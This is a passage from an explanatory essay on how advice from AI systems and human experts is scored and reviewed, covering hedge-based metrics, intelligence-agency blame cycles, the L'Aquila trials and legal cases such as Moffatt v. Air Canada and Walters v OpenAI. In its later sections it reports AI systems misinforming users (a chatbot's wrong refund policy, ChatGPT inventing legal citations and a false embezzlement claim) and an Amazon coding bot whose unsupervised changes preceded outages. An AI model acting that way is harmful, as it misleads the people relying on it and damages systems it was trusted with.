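Yeh and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how much readers would have to change their beliefs after learning the truth. It counts the change more heavily when the readers agreed with one another. They intend it for comparing statements, and it would make a poor reward for an advisor. When readers agree closely that a statement means probability m, their formula gives a penalty of about

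(1 − m)/(2m) if the statement is right, and m/(2(1 − m)) if it is wrong.

An advisor that is 90% confident in a claim and words it accordingly has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.5. If it chooses words that readers take to mean 75%, its expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.167 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the measure rewards advisors for understating their confidence. The penalty also shrinks towards zero as readers disagree more about what a phrase means, so an advisor would be safest using phrases that every reader interprets differently.

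The same researchers also built a system that rewrites answers, looking for hedges that convey a corrected level of confidence. It makes the correction by comparing the average confidence read into earlier answers with whether those answers were right. In the best case, this reduced calibration error by 58% on the kind of questions used to tune the system. But the system learns what hedges mean from language models, and the managers who act on the advice may read those hedges differently.

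People find it hard to agree on what counts as a hedge. Sadi's two raters had written definitions but agreed only moderately about the wording until they reread the definitions and scored it again. Longer advice is harder to score because one "probably" may apply to a single claim or to a whole paragraph.

Some hedged sentences can't be scored. "The move could run into difficulties" may suggest a probability, but no outcome would clearly contradict it. The overseer has to define the event before the advisor answers, and it is then simpler to ask for a number as well.

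### Advice that never enters a record

Tournament organisers choose questions that a public source can settle, usually within months. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are unlike the novel situations its clients ask about. Many market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. In Dominus's data, half were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

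Much of the advice that companies want can't be checked against a clear outcome. Managers may disagree for years about whether a warehouse move succeeded, and nobody learns how a rejected plan would have turned out. By the time a result arrives, the developer may have replaced the AI advisor several times, leaving the company to judge a system it no longer uses.

Advice from AI often can't be scored because nobody kept it. A user may ask a chatbot about a plan, rephrase the question until the answer sounds encouraging, and save none of the conversation. Scoring that advice later would require a record of the date, the exact question, every answer and the predicted event.

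A bot's tournament record is also a poor guide to how the same language model will answer in an ordinary chat. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered dozens of its own bots, which used different models with the same simple prompt, and only one finished in the top 20. The winner, according to its maker, ran several searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts from more than one model. A user who asks a model one question gets these extra steps only if the product includes them.

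Finally, these benchmarks score only the forecast, so an advisor could top either leaderboard while giving misleading reasons for its forecasts. De Neufville argues that decision makers can do little with the probability of one outcome unless they also know why it is likely and what would change it.

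## How agencies, courts and companies review failures one at a time

Because so little advice is recorded and scored, institutions usually judge advisors by investigating the cases that went badly. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to connect the dots before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and soon afterward for connecting too many when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers call this swing between opposite criticisms "accountability ping-pong".

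### How blame moves the threshold for warning

Pressure to avoid missing threats can make analysts quicker to warn without making them better at recognising threats, as in the example of the three analysts looking for secret nuclear programmes.

Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 reports of suspicious activity, 20 of which concern real plots. The evidence is usually stronger for real plots, but some harmless reports look just as alarming.

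| Analysts | Plots caught | Plots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to warn | 12 | 8 | 104 |
| Quick to warn | 18 | 2 | 393 |
| Better at telling plots from harmless reports | 18 | 2 | 104 |

These figures assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for both real plots and harmless reports, and that the average for real plots is 1.5 standard deviations higher, or 2.5 for the better analysts. The slow and quick analysts are equally skilled.

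A commission that investigates one of the eight missed plots will urge the slow analysts to warn sooner. If they do, they will miss six fewer plots and the reform will look like a success, although it adds about 290 false alarms. After one of those false alarms contributes to a war, the next commission will urge restraint. Neither commission makes the analysts better at recognising plots. Tetlock and Mellers call this the "beta-shift cycle", after the symbol for the warning threshold in signal detection theory. They add that nobody knows how skilled the US agencies are or how much better anyone could do, and that nobody will ever find out by assigning blame this way.

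A developer who retrains an AI advisor after each failure that newspapers report could start the same cycle. The developer would notice this only by testing the new version on harmless cases as well as on the kind that went wrong.

### Why blame rewards an unclear record

Agencies that expect blame for any clear mistake also have a reason to avoid clear statements. The safest estimate is honest and informative but also as "qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable" as the agency can manage, as Tetlock and Mellers put it. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical example about a change of leadership in North Korea. The analyst writes that the country will "quite likely" keep using threats to extort aid, but that the succession raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards confrontation or conciliation. That analyst could claim foresight after a nuclear attack on Seoul, a programme of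 economic reform, a coup or another year of threats.

Officials have also argued that numbers would imply too much rigour, and that words are a suitable way to express uncertainty. Tetlock and Mellers reject both arguments, because a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. They take more seriously the objection that intelligence agencies deal with unique events, which have no past frequencies, but answer that agencies can still score many such forecasts together.

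Their remedy begins with both political parties agreeing on a neutral accuracy score. Analysts would then give honest odds, and elected officials would decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If officials think it is 20 times as bad, they should act on any threat with a probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%, and would have no need to press analysts for higher estimates. But few politicians want to admit that they would accept any risk of missing a radiological bomb, so some may prefer to keep blaming the agencies.

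The other part of the remedy is "adversarial collaboration", in which rival camps agree in advance on what would count against each of them. A camp that is 90% sure China's aims are defensive might agree to lower that to 75% if the Chinese navy becomes more aggressive than the camp expected. This treats the navy's behaviour as evidence of 3 to 1 against the camp's view, about as much as one failure at 90% provided against the overconfident advisor. The camp could still argue that the government had carried out the camp's preferred policy badly, but it would already have failed a test it had agreed to.

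Agencies could also use accuracy scores to check whether their case reviews work. Supervisors rate analysts on how well they follow official standards, on the theory that good procedure produces accurate judgments. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the agencies have a huge number of these ratings and could compare them with the analysts' later accuracy. They also found no evidence that the techniques taught to every trainee had the promised benefits.

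But an agency that goes first may lose credibility by revealing its mistakes, and a prediction market may turn out to forecast better than the agency's analysts.

The agencies already reviewed failures and successes in retrospect before Tetlock and Mellers wrote, and they had a directive on analytic standards, though only the last of the eight standards that Tetlock and Mellers list concerns accuracy. Since then, an intelligence research agency has sponsored the forecasting tournament described earlier, and tables of standard probability terms like Kent's have become routine in US estimates, although analysts sometimes ignore them. An analyst who uses a standard term commits to a range, and an overseer can score its midpoint, but someone still has to record the outcomes and add up the results.

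### Whether the advisor took reasonable care

Courts also start from a single failure, but in a negligence case they must decide whether the advisor took reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal used a five-part test for careless advice. The person suing must show that the advisor owed them a duty of care, that the advice was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the advisor gave it negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that doing so caused them a loss.

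In the warehouse case, a forecast of 70% would help the advisor on some parts of this test. The plan's failure doesn't make the forecast untrue, and a company that heard "70%" can't reasonably act as though success were certain. But the forecast doesn't show that the advisor took care. An advisor that never read the floor survey in its files was careless whatever probability it gave.

The person suing only has to show that carelessness is more likely than not. In the earlier example, one failure at 90% confidence left only a 25% chance that the advisor was overconfident, which falls short of that standard. But if one advisor in ten is idle, and an omission is 20 times as common among idle advisors as among the rest, finding that omission in an advisor's file raises the chance that the advisor is idle from 10% to 20/29, or 69%. A court can therefore reach a verdict from one file even when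 the failure alone would not be enough.

### The L'Aquila earthquake trials

The most famous prosecution of forecasters also concerned a lack of care rather than a failure to predict an earthquake. In early 2009, a series of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television journalist that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. An official commission of experts then met on 31 March to assess the risk. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of many of the dead said the remark about energy had persuaded them that they were in no danger.

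In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge held that their "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis had unjustifiably reassured residents and led some to stay indoors on the night of the earthquake. As Eos pointed out, the prosecution had not accused them of failing to predict it. Thousands of scientists and technical experts signed petitions in protest. Shore (2012), a physicist in Pisa, called their outrage misguided in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*. The prosecutor had agreed from the start that nobody could predict an earthquake, and Shore thought scientists had neglected their duty to communicate clearly with the public.

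Appeal judges acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) summarises the judges' 389 pages of reasons. The judges agreed that official reassurances had kept some victims indoors, but blamed only De Bernardinis for those reassurances. The prosecution had argued that the experts broke specific legal duties as members of the commission. The judges found the law too vague for that and asked instead whether the experts had followed the science of the time. They concluded that the experts had, because in their view it was only after L'Aquila that scientists began to take seriously the idea that small earthquakes trigger larger ones. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals in 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from INGV, the national geophysics institute. It also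 upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

Judging experts by the science of the time is like giving a reviewer the file as it stood on the day of the advice. But it requires judges to get the science right, and some scientists think these judges got it wrong. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia told Cartlidge that 99 out of 100 swarms of tremors don't lead to a major earthquake, but a swarm is still an important warning sign.

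In Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk*, the seismologist Thomas Jordan advises scientists to state numerical odds instead of using phrases like "low chance". If the chance of a major earthquake was about 1%, saying so would have let residents weigh that risk against the discomfort of sleeping outdoors.

A court would still have had to ask where the 1% came from and whether the officials had explained it properly. If the chance in an ordinary week were 1 in 100,000, for example, 1% would be a thousandfold increase, and an advisor who left that out would have hidden how unusual the danger was.

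Experts who fear prosecution only for missed warnings will lower their threshold for warning, as intelligence analysts do. If they evacuated a city during every earthquake swarm, 99 in 100 evacuations would prove unnecessary, by Mulargia's figure.

### Who answers for an AI's mistake

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but could not get the refund.

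Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

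Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The chatbot also gave its answer without a hedge, so the tribunal didn't have to consider one. A hedge would have been hard to defend, because the airline knew its own policy. If the chatbot had said a refund was 70% likely, the other 30% would have reflected only a failure to look up the policy.

Courts have also held professionals responsible for AI mistakes that they passed on. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes several US cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then vouched for them when the court asked questions. The judge sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a judge identified nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. But in *United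 States v. Cohen*, the court declined to impose sanctions because nobody had established bad faith.

Lawyers in the early cases often pleaded that they hadn't known an AI system could make up a case. Restrepo and colleagues reply with a mathematical argument that such errors are foreseeable. They model a single attention head, the component a language model uses to weigh earlier words when choosing the next one. In their simulated brief, it produces six correct pieces of legal analysis and then an invented case, so a lawyer who checked only the first few paragraphs would have found no errors.

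The model is too simple to predict when a real system will invent something. It has one head where real systems have many, and the researchers assigned the numbers that represent each kind of content. They acknowledge that courts don't need the model. The stronger argument that these errors are foreseeable is that they had already happened repeatedly, and that since 2024 the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to understand the tools' limitations before using them. An error is foreseeable in this sense if a careful person would guard against it, even without knowing when it will occur.

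By the same reasoning, an advisor that gives a plan a 30% chance of failure has warned the company to prepare for failure. If the company then signs a lease it can't get out of and the plan fails, the company is partly responsible for the loss. Stating a probability therefore spares the advisor some of the blame, which is fair provided the 30% came from careful work.

### Warnings that apply to every answer

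Companies that sell AI systems often rely on a much broader warning. The latest version of Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* describes its consumer chatbot, Copilot, as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells users not to rely on it for important advice and to use it at their own risk. Users also agree to cover Microsoft's losses from any claims arising from their use. These terms generally don't apply to the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechSpot contrasted the wording with Microsoft's heavy promotion of Copilot. Microsoft later confirmed that the description needed updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

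A blanket disclaimer is much less useful than a probability for each answer. Suppose a company asks an AI advisor 100 questions and 90 of the answers are right. A wrong answer costs the company $300, and checking an answer costs $50. If the company has only a warning that any answer may be wrong, it can check everything for $5,000 or check nothing and lose about $3,000. Now suppose the advisor gives 80 answers a 95% chance of being right and the other 20 a 70% chance, and these probabilities are calibrated. Leaving an answer unchecked then costs $15 on average in the first group and $90 in the second. The company should check only the 20 doubtful answers, for an expected cost of 80 × $15 + 20 × $50 = $2,200.

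The disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. No outcome could contradict it, so nobody can score it. If courts uphold it, users bear the harm from errors, and the developer has less reason to prevent them.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters had sued after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it falsely said that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The ruling, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact, because he knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen repeated warnings. The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a product it knew could make mistakes. Walters had offered no evidence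 of what a careful publisher would have done differently.

The ruling offers limited guidance for other cases. Walters conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and Tedone (2026) stresses in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court had three independent reasons to reject the claim. Goldman points out that measuring care against industry practice favours OpenAI, because a company that large more or less sets the industry's standards.

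The journalist knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot and lost money by trusting it. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

### What a case review can do that a score can't

If Air Canada's chatbot had answered the previous 9,999 customers correctly, its score would have been excellent, but Moffatt would still have lost $650. A court can order the company to compensate the person it harmed. The results can be uneven, because each claimant has to prove that the advice caused their own loss. After the L'Aquila earthquake, a civil court ordered the Italian government to compensate some victims' families for De Bernardinis's reassurances (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced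 to compensate the victims' families*). But the families of seven students who died in the same earthquake lost their case. The court found that the students' own imprudence had contributed to their deaths, and ordered the families to pay about €14,000 in legal costs (ANSA, *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths*, 2024).

A case review can also explain a failure. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could correct it. A poor score would have shown that something was wrong, but not which sentence to change. The tribunal also assumed that Air Canada's evidence on the discounted fare would not have helped its case, because the airline denied Moffatt's figure without offering its own. An overseer could adopt the same rule for an AI provider that can't produce the records behind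 a piece of advice.

Finally, a review can determine who was responsible. In the L'Aquila case, the appeal judges distinguished the official who spoke to the journalist from the experts who didn't. A score for the reassurances would have been equally bad whoever gave them. With AI advice, the responsible party may be the developer, the company that deployed the system or the person who acted on its answer.

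Companies that review their own failures have a stake in how they assign responsibility. At Amazon, engineers let an AI coding bot make changes without enough oversight, and at least two outages of its cloud service followed. TechSpot reports that the company later called these incidents user error rather than AI failure. The engineers may well have been at fault for not supervising the bot, but its changes may still have been unsound. If a company attributes every such incident to its users, the AI system's record will contain no failures. An overseer should count each outage in the bot's record, whoever was to blame, and note separately who let the bot work unsupervised.
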